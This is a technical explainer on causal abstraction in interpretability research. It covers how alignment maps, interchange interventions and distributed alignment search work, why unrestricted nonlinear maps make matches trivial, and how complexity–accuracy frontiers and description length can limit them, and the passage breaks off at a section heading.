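# Limits on causal alignment maps other than linearity: complexity, downstream readability and generalization

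## What an alignment map does, and why an unrestricted one proves nothing

Causal abstraction is a framework for testing whether a neural network implements a particular algorithm. It belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies how trained networks arrive at their outputs. A researcher writes down a guess about the network's steps as an algorithm, then changes one intermediate value in the algorithm and makes the corresponding change inside the network. If the outputs of the algorithm and the network match over many such changes, the guess gains support.

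A network's internal activity is a long list of numbers, and nothing labels which of them stand for which variable of the algorithm. An alignment map specifies this correspondence. If the map can be any invertible function, almost every network matches almost every algorithm, so a match is no evidence that the network implements the algorithm. Most researchers therefore allow only linear maps. Other options are to report the accuracy of a match alongside the complexity of its map, to require that the rest of the network can read the variable and does use it, or to require that the map work on inputs outside the data used to fit it.

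### How an intervention works

A neural network transforms its input through a series of layers. The layers between the input and the output are called hidden layers. Each hidden layer produces one number per neuron, and the list of these numbers is the layer's hidden state for that input. We can picture a hidden state as a point in a space with one dimension per neuron. In a simple feed-forward network, the later layers receive only this hidden state, so it determines the output.

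The algorithm takes the form of a causal graph, a diagram with a node for each variable and arrows showing which variables feed into which. A standard example is the hierarchical equality task. The input is four objects w, x, y and z, and the answer is "true" if both pairs match or neither does, that is, if (w = x) = (y = z). One algorithm for the task has two intermediate variables, one for each equality, and compares them at the end. Another computes only w = x as an intermediate step. A third copies w and computes the answer in the last step. All three give the same answer to every input, so ordinary testing cannot distinguish them.

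An interchange intervention runs the algorithm on a base input but gives one variable the value it takes on a second input, the source. Suppose the base is (A, A, B, C), where the left pair matches and the right pair does not, so the answer is "false". In the source (D, E, F, F), the left pair does not match. Putting the source's left equality value into the base run gives the algorithm two mismatched pairs, so it now answers "true". If a network really computes the left equality, making the same swap inside it should change its answer too.

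Early work made the swap by overwriting a chosen group of neurons. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) uses a tiny network to show how this can fail. The network takes two bits, a and b, and outputs a AND b. Its hidden layer has two neurons, which hold the coordinates of the point (a, b) after a 20-degree rotation. The output layer adds the two neurons' values, subtracts 1.8 and outputs 1 if the result is positive. The proposed algorithm stores a in a variable v and outputs v AND b.

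Take (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source, and swap v. The algorithm now has v = 1 and b = 1, so it outputs 1. In the network the base gives the hidden state (−0.34, 0.94) and the source gives (0.60, 1.28). Overwriting the first neuron produces (0.60, 0.94), which adds up to 1.54. That is below 1.8, so the network outputs 0 and the match fails. But each neuron carries a mixture of both bits, so the swap moved some of b along with a. An alignment map separates them first:

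1. Apply the map. Here it turns both hidden states back by 20 degrees, which gives (0, 1) for the base and (1, 1) for the source.
2. Swap the coordinates assigned to the variable. Replacing the base's first coordinate with the source's gives (1, 1).
3. Invert the map. Turning (1, 1) forward by 20 degrees gives the hidden state (0.60, 1.28).
4. Run the remaining layers. The two numbers add up to 1.88, which exceeds 1.8, and the network outputs 1, as the algorithm predicts.

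If φ is the map and g is the later layers, the network's output after the intervention is g(φ⁻¹(z′)), where z′ takes the variable's coordinates from φ(source state) and all the others from φ(base state). The map has to be invertible because the new coordinates must be converted back into a hidden state before the later layers can run. Invertibility also ensures that applying the map and undoing it without a swap leaves the hidden state unchanged.

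Interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA, is the share of base–source pairs for which the network's output after the swap matches the algorithm's. On a yes-or-no task with balanced answers, random guessing gives an IIA of about 50%.

In a real network, nobody knows the right rotation beforehand. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger and colleagues introduced, looks for it by gradient descent, the same step-by-step error reduction that trains networks. The researcher decides how many coordinates each variable gets. The algorithm supplies the correct output for each swap, and the search adjusts the map, but not the network, to make that output more likely. On the hierarchical equality task, in a network with 16 neurons per layer, DAS found a rotation of the first hidden layer with an IIA of 100% for the algorithm with two equalities. A brute-force search over groups of neurons reached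 at most 60%. The algorithm that copies w reached only 52% with the same number of coordinates for its variable. These scores come from the same pairs that the search used for fitting. On those pairs, DAS with rotations distinguished between algorithms that give the same outputs for the same inputs.

The map class is the set of maps that a search may choose from. The smallest class contains only the identity map, which leaves the neurons as they are. Rotations form a larger class, and invertible linear maps, which can also stretch and shear, form a larger one still. Even larger classes include nonlinear maps such as reversible networks, which are neural networks whose input can be computed from their output. Enlarging the class can raise the best achievable IIA but never lower it, so a score means little unless we know the class. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*,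 Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) make this dependence part of their definition, so that a system implements an algorithm only relative to a class of allowed translations.

### What happens when the class has no limit

The AND network has four possible inputs and so four hidden states. The argument works for any four distinct points in the plane. One map sends the hidden state for input (a, b) to the point (a, b). Another sends it to (a XOR b, b), where a XOR b is 1 when the bits differ and 0 when they agree.

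| Input (a, b) | Network's output | Coordinates under the first map | Coordinates under the XOR map |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| (0, 1) | 0 | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |
| (1, 0) | 0 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| (1, 1) | 1 | (1, 1) | (0, 1) |

Both maps send the four states to four different points, so both are invertible on those states, and each extends to an invertible map of the whole plane. Four bases and four sources give 16 possible swaps.

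The map to (a, b) supports the algorithm already described, with v = a and output v AND b. Swapping in the source's first bit, a′, produces the point (a′, b), which the inverse turns into the hidden state for the input (a′, b). The network then outputs a′ AND b, as the algorithm predicts, so all 16 swaps pass.

The XOR map supports a different algorithm, which computes v = a XOR b and then outputs b AND NOT v. This also gives the right answer for every input, since when b is 1, v is 0 exactly when a is 1. Write v′ for the source's value of v. The swap produces (v′, b), and the inverse map turns this into the hidden state for the input with first bit v′ XOR b and second bit b. The network then outputs (v′ XOR b) AND b, which equals the algorithm's output, b AND NOT v′, so all 16 swaps pass again.

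The two claims differ in substance. Suppose the base is (1, 1) and the source is (0, 0). Swapping a changes it from 1 to 0 in the base, so the output falls to 0. Swapping a XOR b leaves the output at 1, because a XOR b is 0 in both inputs. Each algorithm correctly predicts the result of its own swap, because the two maps edit the network differently. A perfect IIA therefore does not show whether the layer holds a or a XOR b.

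Geiger, Harding and Icard give a similar example for hierarchical equality. Their circuit computes the left equality and, separately, computes the final answer directly from all four inputs. No part of it computes the right equality. With its variables suitably recoded, the circuit still matches the algorithm that computes both equalities, although setting one recoded variable can require changing two of the circuit's mechanisms at once. Several algorithms have been found to fit one network in other cases too, and *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Maniu and colleagues, 2025) examines this as a question of whether mechanistic explanations are unique.

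### The general theorem

In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that the two-bit result holds more generally. For any algorithm and any network that meet five assumptions, there are invertible maps, one for each layer, that make every interchange intervention on the network produce the output the algorithm predicts.

The first assumption is that the possible inputs are countable, meaning that they could be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, as texts and digital images can. Second, different inputs must lead to different hidden states at every layer, so that no layer loses information about the input. Third, for every layer and every possible output, some setting of the layer's neurons must make the later layers select that output outright, even if no real input ever produces that setting. Fourth, the network must be large enough to give each variable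 of the algorithm its own neuron, in the right order of computation, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer. Fifth, the network must solve the task, so that its outputs match the algorithm's when there is no intervention.

These assumptions are mild for a modern language model. Sutter and colleagues proved that a transformer, the architecture behind such models, represents different inputs differently with probability one when its weights are random real numbers. The assumption about reachable outputs can fail, because a model with a large vocabulary may have words it can never rank first, but Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that this is rare in practice.

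The proof builds the map in two stages. Only countably many hidden states can arise in a layer from actual inputs and from swaps in earlier layers, whereas a single coordinate can take uncountably many real values. The map can therefore give each of these hidden states a unique value in every coordinate. Any one coordinate is then enough to identify the whole hidden state, and from that the value of any variable the algorithm has computed so far. So the coordinate assigned to v determines v, as the definition of abstraction requires.

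A swap produces a point with the source's serial number in one coordinate and the base's in the rest. No hidden state from the first stage has mixed serial numbers, so we can still choose where the inverse map sends this point. The mixed point identifies both the base and the source, which is enough to calculate the algorithm's output. Sutter and colleagues have the inverse send it to a hidden state from which the later layers give exactly that output. Such a state exists because the later layers can produce every output. There are uncountably many such states, since a small enough change to a hidden state does not change the network's choice. There are only countably many swaps, so each mixed point can be assigned a different hidden state and the map stays invertible.

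The network supplies only a separate hidden state for each input and a way to reach each output. The map carries out the algorithm in between, much as a lookup table would. The two-bit example is more troubling than the theorem in one respect. The theorem's map sends mixed points to hidden states that no real input produces, which a check for unnatural activations might catch. That check would not help with the two-bit example, where every swap lands on a hidden state that some real input produces.

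The proof assumes that the network solves the task, but the experiments in the same paper violate this assumption. Using reversible networks as maps, Sutter and colleagues reached an IIA of 100% or close to it on language models that cannot do the task, including models with random weights. This is possible because the proof depends on the network being correct only where a swap leaves the hidden state unchanged, as when the base and the source are the same input. There the map and its inverse cancel out, and the network gives its ordinary answer, right or wrong. In all other cases, the freely chosen inverse determines the output. A network that cannot do the task still fails the definition of abstraction, which also requires agreement on ordinary runs. An IIA averaged over pairs of different inputs does not reflect that failure, so one has to check the network's accuracy without interventions.

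Decades ago, the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle raised a version of this problem. They argued that claims that a physical system implements a computation become trivial if any mapping from physical states to computational states is allowed. A common reply was that the mapping must respect cause and effect. Geiger, Harding and Icard read the new theorem as a stronger form of the old argument, because its maps respect interventions perfectly and still fit everything. They are inclined to accept that the network does implement the algorithm in a minimal sense, since the map gives complete control over the network's outputs, but they think the claim explains little unless it also helps to predict what the network will do in new cases. Sutter and colleagues instead call the unrestricted notion vacuous. The two groups disagree largely about what "implement" means, and on either view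 a perfect score from an unrestricted map does not distinguish one network from another. Sutter and colleagues also note that their theorem proves only that a map exists, not that anyone could learn it from limited data or that a learned map would work on new inputs.

### Why researchers use linear maps

The theorem's construction must handle hidden states one at a time, which a linear map cannot do. In the AND network with the 20-degree turn, this restriction is enough to rule out the XOR algorithm. When the base is (1, 1), the output is 1, and the algorithm requires it to fall to 0 when the source is (0, 1) or (1, 0). Under a linear map, the shift caused by the source (0, 0) is the sum of the shifts caused by those two sources, so it must lower the output layer's total even further. But the algorithm requires the output to stay at 1. Which algorithm is ruled out still depends on the network,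 because the same reasoning would rule out the algorithm with v = a if training had put a XOR b in one hidden neuron and b in the other. Studies of arithmetic, sentiment, factual recall and game playing have all located variables with linear maps. One reason to use these maps is that a later layer can probably extract whatever a linear function can. Another is convenience, as Geiger and colleagues noted that DAS would be well defined for nonlinear maps but harder to run efficiently.

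But the definition of causal abstraction does not require linearity. Networks compute nonlinear functions, and there is no prior reason to expect every variable to occupy a linear subspace (a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional counterpart). Some small recurrent networks store sequences of symbols in a form that no linear subspace isolates. Restricting the map to linear functions would reject a true claim about such a network, and it also lets some false claims through. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) proves that, under certain geometric conditions, an invertible linear map can join a direction that only distinguishes inputs to an unrelated direction that steers the output. It also reports a linear map in a small language model under which the gender of a sentence's subject appeared to control whether the verb was singular or plural, although English has no such rule.

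### Two tests for any restriction

Linearity thus errs in both directions, and any substitute for it faces the same two risks.

A restriction on the alignment map should reject networks that do not implement the algorithm. The clearest cases are networks with random weights, which have learned nothing, and trained networks that cannot do the task, which cannot be running an algorithm that solves it. If a claim would also have passed for these networks, it is a trivial abstraction claim, however high its IIA. Geiger and colleagues ran this kind of check in the original DAS study, on random networks that performed the hierarchical equality task at chance. With small hidden layers, no rotation raised the IIA, but it began to climb once the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-number input. They took this as reassurance that DAS cannot create new behaviour out of random structure,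 but it also means that restricting the map to rotations rejects random networks only when the hidden layer is not too large. A harder case is a network that does the task well by some other algorithm, as in the two-bit example. Random networks cannot test for this, so the check needs a network whose workings are known from another source.

A restriction should also accept variables that a network computes and uses but stores in a nonlinear code. Otherwise, a restriction could do perfectly on random networks by rejecting everything. Testing this second requirement takes a network whose nonlinear code is established independently, either because someone built it in or because other experiments reveal it. A high IIA under a flexible map cannot establish that such a code exists, because a flexible map can score just as well on a network without one.

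## Reporting intervention accuracy against map complexity

Researchers can fit maps of many sizes and report the IIA that each size reaches, instead of banning nonlinear maps. Sutter and colleagues, who proved the triviality theorem, concluded that researchers with no grounds to assume linear encoding may have to study this tradeoff between accuracy and map complexity. Their experiments show how IIA changes with map size in a few small networks and language models.

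### The complexity–accuracy frontier

Let C(φ) be a number that measures the complexity of a map φ. The complexity–accuracy frontier gives the best IIA reachable at each level of complexity:

F(c) = the highest IIA of any map φ with C(φ) ≤ c.

The frontier never falls as c grows, and for networks that meet the theorem's assumptions, it reaches 100% for every algorithm once the maps are flexible enough. Any evidence about the network therefore comes from how low c is when the frontier rises.

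The AND network from the previous section, whose two neurons hold a and b rotated by 20 degrees, can be worked out by hand. The table compares the claim that the layer holds a with the claim that it holds a XOR b. Each swap replaces one coordinate, and the scores cover all 16 pairs of base and source inputs.

| Maps allowed | IIA for v = a | IIA for v = a XOR b |
|---|---|---|
| Identity only | 15 of 16 (94%) | 11 of 16 (69%) |
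| Rotations | 16 of 16 (100%) | 14 of 16 (88%) |
| Any invertible map | 16 of 16 (100%) | 16 of 16 (100%) |

Without any map, overwriting the first neuron for v = a fails only on the pair worked through earlier, and turning the states back by 20 degrees fixes that failure. For v = a XOR b, turning them back by 30 degrees gives 14 matches. No linear map can do better, because at least one swap must fail when the base is (1, 1) and at least one when it is (0, 1). The previous section gives the argument for (1, 1), and the same argument applies to (0, 1).

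Both claims eventually reach 100% intervention accuracy, but the claim about a does so with a simpler map. A single score can be misleading, because a plain rotation reaches 88% on a claim that no linear map can satisfy.

Plotting such a curve is an idea from research on probes, which are classifiers trained to predict a property, such as a word's part of speech, from a network's hidden states. A flexible probe can learn the task on its own, and very simple probes did best on a code that only identifies the word. In *Pareto Probing*, Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020) therefore trained dozens of probes of different sizes on each kind of word representation and plotted accuracy against complexity. They kept the Pareto frontier, the set of probes that no other probe beats on both counts. Their measures of complexity included the size and rank of a linear probe's weight matrix, and the accuracy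 a probe could reach on training data with shuffled labels, which shows how much it can memorise. They summarised each curve by the area under it up to a fixed maximum complexity. For parsing English sentences, with complexity measured by shuffled labels, the area was 0.57 for BERT, a language model that represents words in context. It was 0.40 for fastText, which gives a word the same vector in every sentence, and 0.39 for random vectors. They advised against reporting the area without the curve, because a single number does not show where the accuracy comes from.

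Unlike a probe, which only reads from the network, an alignment map also writes values back into it, so some of the map's flexibility can go into steering the output.

### Computing the curve

The frontier of a real network has to be estimated:

1. Choose a layer, a number of coordinates for each variable, and a list of map classes ordered by size.
2. Fit a map from each class by DAS, using the same data and several random starts.
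3. Measure IIA on base–source pairs that played no part in the fitting.
4. Keep the best score at each size and plot it against size.
5. Repeat the procedure on comparison networks, such as the same network with random weights.

Sutter and colleagues used three kinds of map. For the identity map, they searched for the best neurons to swap, adding them to each variable one at a time. Their linear maps were orthogonal matrices, which are rotations with an optional reflection, but the reflection adds no power here. Their nonlinear maps were reversible networks.

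A layer of a reversible network splits the hidden state into two halves, x₁ and x₂, and computes

y₁ = x₁ + F(x₂), and then y₂ = x₂ + G(y₁),

where F and G are small ordinary networks. To undo the layer, one computes x₂ = y₂ − G(y₁) and then x₁ = y₁ − F(x₂). F and G themselves never need inverting, so they can be as complicated as the researcher likes. The depth of the map is the number of such layers, and its width is the number of neurons inside F and G.

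A class of maps that looks larger does not always contain the smaller one. A single reversible layer cannot reproduce the 20-degree turn over the whole plane, because y₁ always contains x₁ with a weight of exactly 1 and the turn needs a weight of 0.94. With such classes, an accuracy curve plotted from separate fits could fall as the maps grow. Placing a trainable orthogonal map in front of the reversible network fixes this, because setting F and G to zero then recovers the orthogonal map. *Non-linear Interventions on Large Language Models* (2026) uses a similar nesting, with a general invertible map that includes linear maps as a special case.

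The measured curve can also lie below the true one, because gradient descent may miss a good map. When Sutter and colleagues fitted a map to an untrained language model with 31 million parameters, the error stayed flat between 4,000 and 6,000 training steps and then dropped suddenly. A researcher who stopped at step 5,000 would have recorded a failure. A low point on the curve may therefore only mean that the search was too short or that there was too little data, although a high point does show that a map exists.

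### Results on hierarchical equality

In Sutter and colleagues' version of the hierarchical equality task, each object is a list of four numbers. The network had three hidden layers of 16 neurons and answered more than 99% of inputs correctly. For each candidate algorithm, they generated 1.28 million swaps for fitting and 10,000 for testing, and ran every fit ten times. The reversible networks had ten layers and a width of 16.

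The identity map generally scored worst. Orthogonal maps did well in the early layers for the algorithm that computes both equalities and for the one that computes only the left equality, but their IIA dropped substantially in the third layer. When reversible networks were used as maps, both algorithms came close to 100% in every layer. The network being studied therefore seems to compute the equalities early and no longer hold them separately near the output when analyzed with orthogonal maps, but seems to have them available in every layer when analyzed with reversible networks.

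The algorithm that copies the first object stayed near 50% IIA, the level of random guessing, under all three kinds of map. This looks like a counterexample to the theorem, so Sutter and colleagues checked whether the network had lost the information. No two of 1.28 million random inputs gave the same hidden state, and ten repetitions gave the same result. On the swaps used for fitting, the reversible-network map reached over 99% IIA when there were only 1,000 swaps, but no more than 55% with all 1.28 million. The map could memorise a thousand swaps but was too small to represent the function that the theorem describes.

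The distances between hidden states suggest why this function is hard to learn. In the third layer, the closest two states were about 0.0003 apart, while the closest two whose inputs differed in at least one equality were about 0.015 apart, roughly 45 times as far. Among the raw inputs, the same ratio was only about two. The network had moved inputs that share both equality values closer together, and a map that tracks the first object has to separate them again. At this size, the results with nonlinear maps still ruled out one algorithm, but they no longer distinguished between layers for the other two.

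Sutter and colleagues tested how the curve changes with training by fitting maps to the first layer at several stages, with eight coordinates for each equality. On the untrained network, the most complex map exceeded 80% IIA on test pairs in the best of five runs, so an 80% score means little for a map that complex. Simpler maps caught up gradually as training went on.

### Networks with a known algorithm

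As a harder test than untrained networks, Sutter and colleagues built two networks that each do the same task by a different known algorithm. Each input was three pairs of objects, and the correct answer was "true" if the first and second pairs both matched or the second and third pairs both matched. One algorithm computes these two conditions separately and then checks whether either holds. The other computes whether the middle pair matches and whether at least one outer pair does, and then checks that both hold.

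They trained one network to keep the intermediate values of the first algorithm in chosen neurons of its second layer, and another network to do the same for the second algorithm. With identity and orthogonal maps, the built-in algorithm scored perfectly at that layer in both networks, while the rival algorithm scored about 75% in one and about 65% in the other. When the maps were ten-layer reversible networks, the rival almost matched the built-in algorithm's score in the former and fully matched it in the latter.

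The right algorithm could thus be identified only from the simple end of the curve. But training had placed the variables in fixed neurons, which guaranteed that simple maps would find them. The experiment does not show what the curve looks like when a network stores the right variables nonlinearly.

In a network trained on the same task without a prescribed algorithm, the ranking of the two algorithms seems to depend on the complexity of the map. Under orthogonal maps, the algorithm that checks the middle pair scored higher. Under reversible networks with one layer and a width of 4, the other algorithm scored nearly perfectly, while the middle-pair algorithm never reached a perfect score in the trained network's second layer at any width. During training, the other algorithm's IIA in the last two layers rose and then fell under orthogonal maps, but stayed near 100% under reversible networks.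 Sutter and colleagues hypothesise that the network may have first stored the variables in a simple form and later in a nonlinear one.

### Results on language models

The second main task, indirect object identification, uses sentences such as "Anna and Ben found a coin. Ben gave it to", where the right continuation is "Anna". The proposed algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the giver was named first or second. The algorithm then outputs the other name. If a swap changes this variable in the example, the output should become "Ben". Guessing between the two names gives 50% accuracy.

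Sutter and colleagues tested the algorithm on Pythia, a family of language models whose developers released many checkpoints from training. They used models with 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters. The maps acted on the middle layer and swapped half the coordinates. The reversible networks had a width of 64, and they fitted each map in two passes over a million swaps.

Only the two larger models learned the task, yet reversible networks aligned the algorithm with all four. With random weights, the IIA was 100% at every size, but only when the test sentences reused names from the fitting data. Training lowered the IIA for the two smallest models. Sutter and colleagues suspect that the hidden states of small models collapse into a few directions late in training, which makes the information harder for the map to extract. If so, a low IIA can reflect the geometry of the hidden states and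 have little to do with the algorithm.

The model with 410 million parameters began to master the task at around training step 3,000. Maps of different sizes behaved quite differently over the course of its training:

- Reversible networks with eight layers gave a nearly perfect IIA at every checkpoint, including the one with random weights.
- Reversible networks with four layers did almost as well, apart from a dip at step 1,000. At that stage the model may have been predicting common words and mostly ignoring the context.
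- Reversible networks with one or two layers reached a perfect IIA only later in training.
- Orthogonal maps came close to a perfect IIA only in the fully trained model, and their scores roughly followed the model's own accuracy.

Sutter and colleagues repeated part of the experiment on five models of this size that had started from different random weights. Most gave similar results. One model never learned the task. Another learned it, but even the complex maps failed to align with it, probably because they were poorly fitted, so the measured curve for that model may lie below the true one.

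### What the change over training means

The maps needed for a high IIA became simpler as the 410-million-parameter model learned. A natural explanation is that the model learned to do part of the computation that the map otherwise has to do. The hidden state of an untrained model identifies the sentence but is not arranged by who gives and who receives, so the map has to compute the pattern itself and then find a hidden state that produces the required name.

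This does not show which part the model has taken over. A trained model may have learned to represent whether the first or second person is the giver, as the algorithm does, or to represent the name it is about to output in a form that is easy to change. Either would make a high IIA easier to reach, because the curve depends on both the difficulty of reading the variable and the difficulty of steering the output.

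Sutter and colleagues were inclined to conclude from these curves that the model encodes the variable linearly, because orthogonal maps improved as the model did, while eight-layer maps scored the same whether or not the model could do the task. But they could not formally justify this conclusion, which would require a reason why the right map class is the one whose IIA follows the network's accuracy. Orthogonal maps also sometimes scored above the model's own accuracy, meaning that the swapped runs agreed with the algorithm more often than the ordinary runs did. Even a linear map may therefore be learning part of the task.

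### How the measure of complexity changes the curve

The curves for the 410-million-parameter model order the maps by depth, with orthogonal maps as the simplest. Depth is easy to state, but the IIA of one-layer reversible networks on the hierarchical equality task also rose with their width. No rule determines how many extra neurons add as much complexity as an extra layer.

Counting parameters puts every map on one scale, but it ranks the maps in a different order. This model's hidden state has 1,024 numbers at each word position, and an orthogonal matrix of that size has 1,024 × 1,023 / 2 free parameters. The table assumes that F and G each have one hidden layer of 64 neurons.

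| Map | Free parameters | IIA on the trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Reversible network, 1 layer | 132,224 | Perfect |
| Reversible network, 2 layers | 264,448 | Perfect |
| Orthogonal | 523,776 | Close to perfect |
| Reversible network, 4 layers | 528,896 | Nearly perfect |
| Reversible network, 8 layers | 1,057,792 | Nearly perfect |

By this count the orthogonal map is not on the frontier, because a reversible network with a quarter of its parameters reaches higher intervention accuracy. In the 16-neuron network for hierarchical equality, the orthogonal map has fewer parameters than the reversible network, with 120 free parameters compared with 560 for a single reversible layer of width 16.

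Many of the orthogonal map's parameters have no effect on the swap. If the swap covers k of d coordinates, the result depends only on which k-dimensional subspace they span, so rotating the axes within that subspace doesn't change it. Specifying the subspace takes k(d − k) numbers, which is 262,144 when half of the 1,024 coordinates belong to the variable and 1,023 when only one does. The map's complexity therefore depends on the number of swapped coordinates, even if the map class stays the same.

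Researchers usually set the number of coordinates to swap by hand. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) notes that standard DAS requires a manual search over this number, while a variant called Boundless DAS learns it together with the rotation. Using more coordinates often raises IIA, as it did on hierarchical equality. But swapping all of them copies the source's entire hidden state, so the network gives the source's answer regardless of the base. A large subspace can also give low accuracy. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) used Boundless DAS to look for the carried digit in four-digit addition in two versions of a language model. The learned subspaces were large, but swapping them produced the predicted answer in only 1.6% and 12.5% of new problems.

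A small change in the parameter count can also come with a large change in what a map can do. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter and colleagues looked for the carry in two-digit addition in Llama 3.1 8B, a language model with 4,096 numbers in each hidden state. Rotations did not find it, but rotations followed by an invertible two-by-two matrix did. Sutter and colleagues argue that the variable found this way was spurious, so a false claim can pass the test with a map near the simple end of the curve. The extra matrix adds only four parameters to more than eight million, but it lets the map read a variable along one direction and write it along another, whereas a rotation has to use the same direction for both. For a swap of one coordinate, an arbitrary invertible matrix could do no more than this. The extra matrix doubles the number of parameters that affect the swap, from 4,095 to 8,190. Some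 studies, such as *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025), allow arbitrary invertible matrices from the start, so "linear" covers more maps in their results than in studies of rotations.

Description length, a more general measure, is the number of bits needed to write down the map in an agreed code, optionally plus the bits needed to correct its errors. A map with probability p under the code takes −log₂ p bits, so choosing a code amounts to choosing a prior over maps. Pimentel and colleagues objected to this for probes, because a researcher can always choose a prior that favours some probes over others. In the AND network, a code with a short symbol for XOR would make the XOR map look almost as simple as the rotation.

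*From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) deals with this by splitting the description length of an explanation into two parts. The first is the length needed to describe the model's structure, which depends only on the model. The second is the length needed to interpret its components, which depends on the interpreter's frame of reference. An alignment map belongs to the second part, so the split shows where the subjectivity lies but doesn't remove it. It is also unclear what should be described. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) notes that a short description of the parameters a network uses is only a proxy for a short description of its computation. The same applies to a map, since a few parameters can define a complicated function.

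Pimentel and colleagues used memorisation as a measure of complexity partly because it requires no prior. The equivalent for alignment maps would be to replace the algorithm's outputs with random ones and count how many swaps a map can still fit. The result for the algorithm that copies the first object gives a rough range for this limit, between 1,000 and 1.28 million swaps for a ten-layer reversible network. Pimentel and colleagues also recommended stating whether a measure applies to a whole class or to one fitted member of it. Depth describes the class, so a plot against depth would count an eight-layer network as complex even if the map it learned was close to linear.

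### What a frontier can and cannot establish

A frontier shows how IIA grows with map complexity, but it gives no threshold for accepting or rejecting the claim that a model implements an algorithm. A reader who requires a perfect score under orthogonal maps and one who accepts maps with eight reversible layers can look at the same curve and disagree about that claim.

Comparing curves is more informative. In the 410-million-parameter model, maps with one or two reversible layers separate the trained model from the untrained one, but eight-layer maps do not. This supports the relative claim that the variable is easier to reach after training than before. The comparison depends less on how complexity is measured because the same map class is used for both models. It also exposes trivial abstraction claims. However, it does not show whether a trained network that scores higher uses the proposed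 algorithm or has only become easier to steer.

The frontier handles nonlinear codes better because it doesn't exclude them in advance. If a network stores a variable nonlinearly, accuracy should stay low for linear maps and rise once the maps are flexible enough. But an untrained network gives a curve of the same shape, because the map itself does the computation. In the task with three pairs, nonlinear maps often exceeded 80% accuracy on untrained networks. The nearly perfect scores that suggested a nonlinear code in the trained network have to be compared with that figure. The remaining gap of less than 20 points could come from a nonlinear code or from hidden states that training made easier for the map to use.

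## Choosing how much complexity to allow

A complexity–accuracy frontier supports a conclusion only once researchers decide how complex the map may be. Sutter and colleagues note that researchers who train probes faced the same decision and tried several rules without settling on one. One rule penalizes a map for its length. Another subtracts the score that the same kind of map reaches when there is nothing to find. An idea from complexity theory is to require the map to do less computation than the algorithm being attributed to the network.

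### Charging the map for its length

The minimum description length principle turns description length into a rule: choose the map for which the map and its corrections take the fewest bits in total. For an alignment map φ and N swaps, the quantity to minimise is

L(φ) + L(errors | φ).

L(φ) is the length of the map, and L(errors | φ) is the number of bits needed to correct the swaps on which the network's output differs from the algorithm's prediction. If the task has yes-or-no answers, identifying the k failed swaps is enough to correct them. This takes about log₂(N + 1) bits to state k and log₂ C(N, k) bits to specify which of the N swaps failed, where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k swaps from N.

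The numbers in this comparison are illustrative. The simpler map takes 200 bits and fails on 5% of swaps, while the more complex map takes 2,000 bits and never fails.

| Map | Total for 1,000 swaps | Total for 10,000 swaps |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap, 5% errors | 200 + 292 = 492 bits | 200 + 2,871 = 3,071 bits |
| Costly, no errors | 2,000 + 10 = 2,010 bits | 2,000 + 13 = 2,013 bits |

The choice of map changes at about 6,300 swaps, even though the network, the maps and their error rates stay the same. In ordinary statistics this is reasonable, because more observations justify a more detailed hypothesis. But a researcher can produce as many swaps as they like, and a thousand inputs give a million base–source pairs. With enough swaps, an error-free map of fixed length beats every map that makes errors.

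The map in the triviality theorem makes no errors, and it can have a short description. A small program can compute it by brute force instead of storing an enormous lookup table. The program finds the input behind a hidden state by running the network on possible inputs until one produces that state, and it uses a similar search to find a hidden state that gives the required output. Anyone checking the claim already has the network and the algorithm, so the description need not include them. The program would be hopelessly slow, but description length does not count running time.

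Counting the bits needed to specify each parameter closes this loophole but can penalize legitimate maps too heavily. The orthogonal maps that Sutter and colleagues fitted to the 410-million-parameter model swapped half of its 1,024 coordinates. Specifying such a subspace takes 262,144 numbers, or just over a million bits at four bits each. The fitting data consisted of a million swaps with two possible names as answers, so listing the answers would take a million bits. By this count, the nearly perfect linear map compresses nothing. A map that swaps a single coordinate needs only 1,023 numbers, or about 16,000 bits at 16 bits each, and would easily save more bits than it uses.

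*From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* starts from the same two-part formula, applied to explanations of models in general, but instead of minimising the sum, it sets a minimum level of faithfulness and looks for the simplest explanation that reaches it. A statistician needs the sum because noisy data make it unclear how closely a hypothesis should fit, whereas a network's behaviour can be computed exactly. The user still has to choose the minimum. In the illustrative comparison, a minimum of 90% accuracy selects the simpler map and a minimum of 99% selects the more complex one, however many swaps there are.

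The same framework requires an explanation to be faithful to each component it covers, because "a mathematical function" would be a correct description of every component. It also has a parsimony criterion, under which rewriting a model as simpler parts is an improvement only if it saves at least as many bits in describing the parts as it adds in interpreting them. A decomposition that turns linear variables into nonlinear ones can therefore be worse than the original, even if its parts are simpler.

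Description length separates rival algorithms better than a single IIA score does. In the AND network from the earlier sections, without any map, the claim that the layer holds *a* fails on one of 16 swaps, and correcting that error takes about 8 bits. The claim that the layer holds *a* XOR *b* needs a special map to avoid errors. Stating that there are no errors takes about 4 bits, so the XOR claim has the shorter description only if the code can describe its map in fewer than 4 more bits. A nonlinear map can also shorten the total description if it removes enough errors to offset its extra length.

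Preferring short explanations can still lead to a false one if the data are too poor. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025), which argues for stricter statistical standards in the field, gives a small example. A system copies an input bit X into two places, A and B, and outputs A OR B. On ordinary runs, an explanation that mentions only A predicts every output, and so does one that mentions only B. Both are shorter than the true explanation, and they are the same length, so length gives no reason to prefer either. If A is set to 1 when X is 0, the system outputs 1, but the explanation that mentions only B predicts 0. The errors in the formula must therefore be measured on interventions as well as ordinary runs.

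### Subtracting the score on a control

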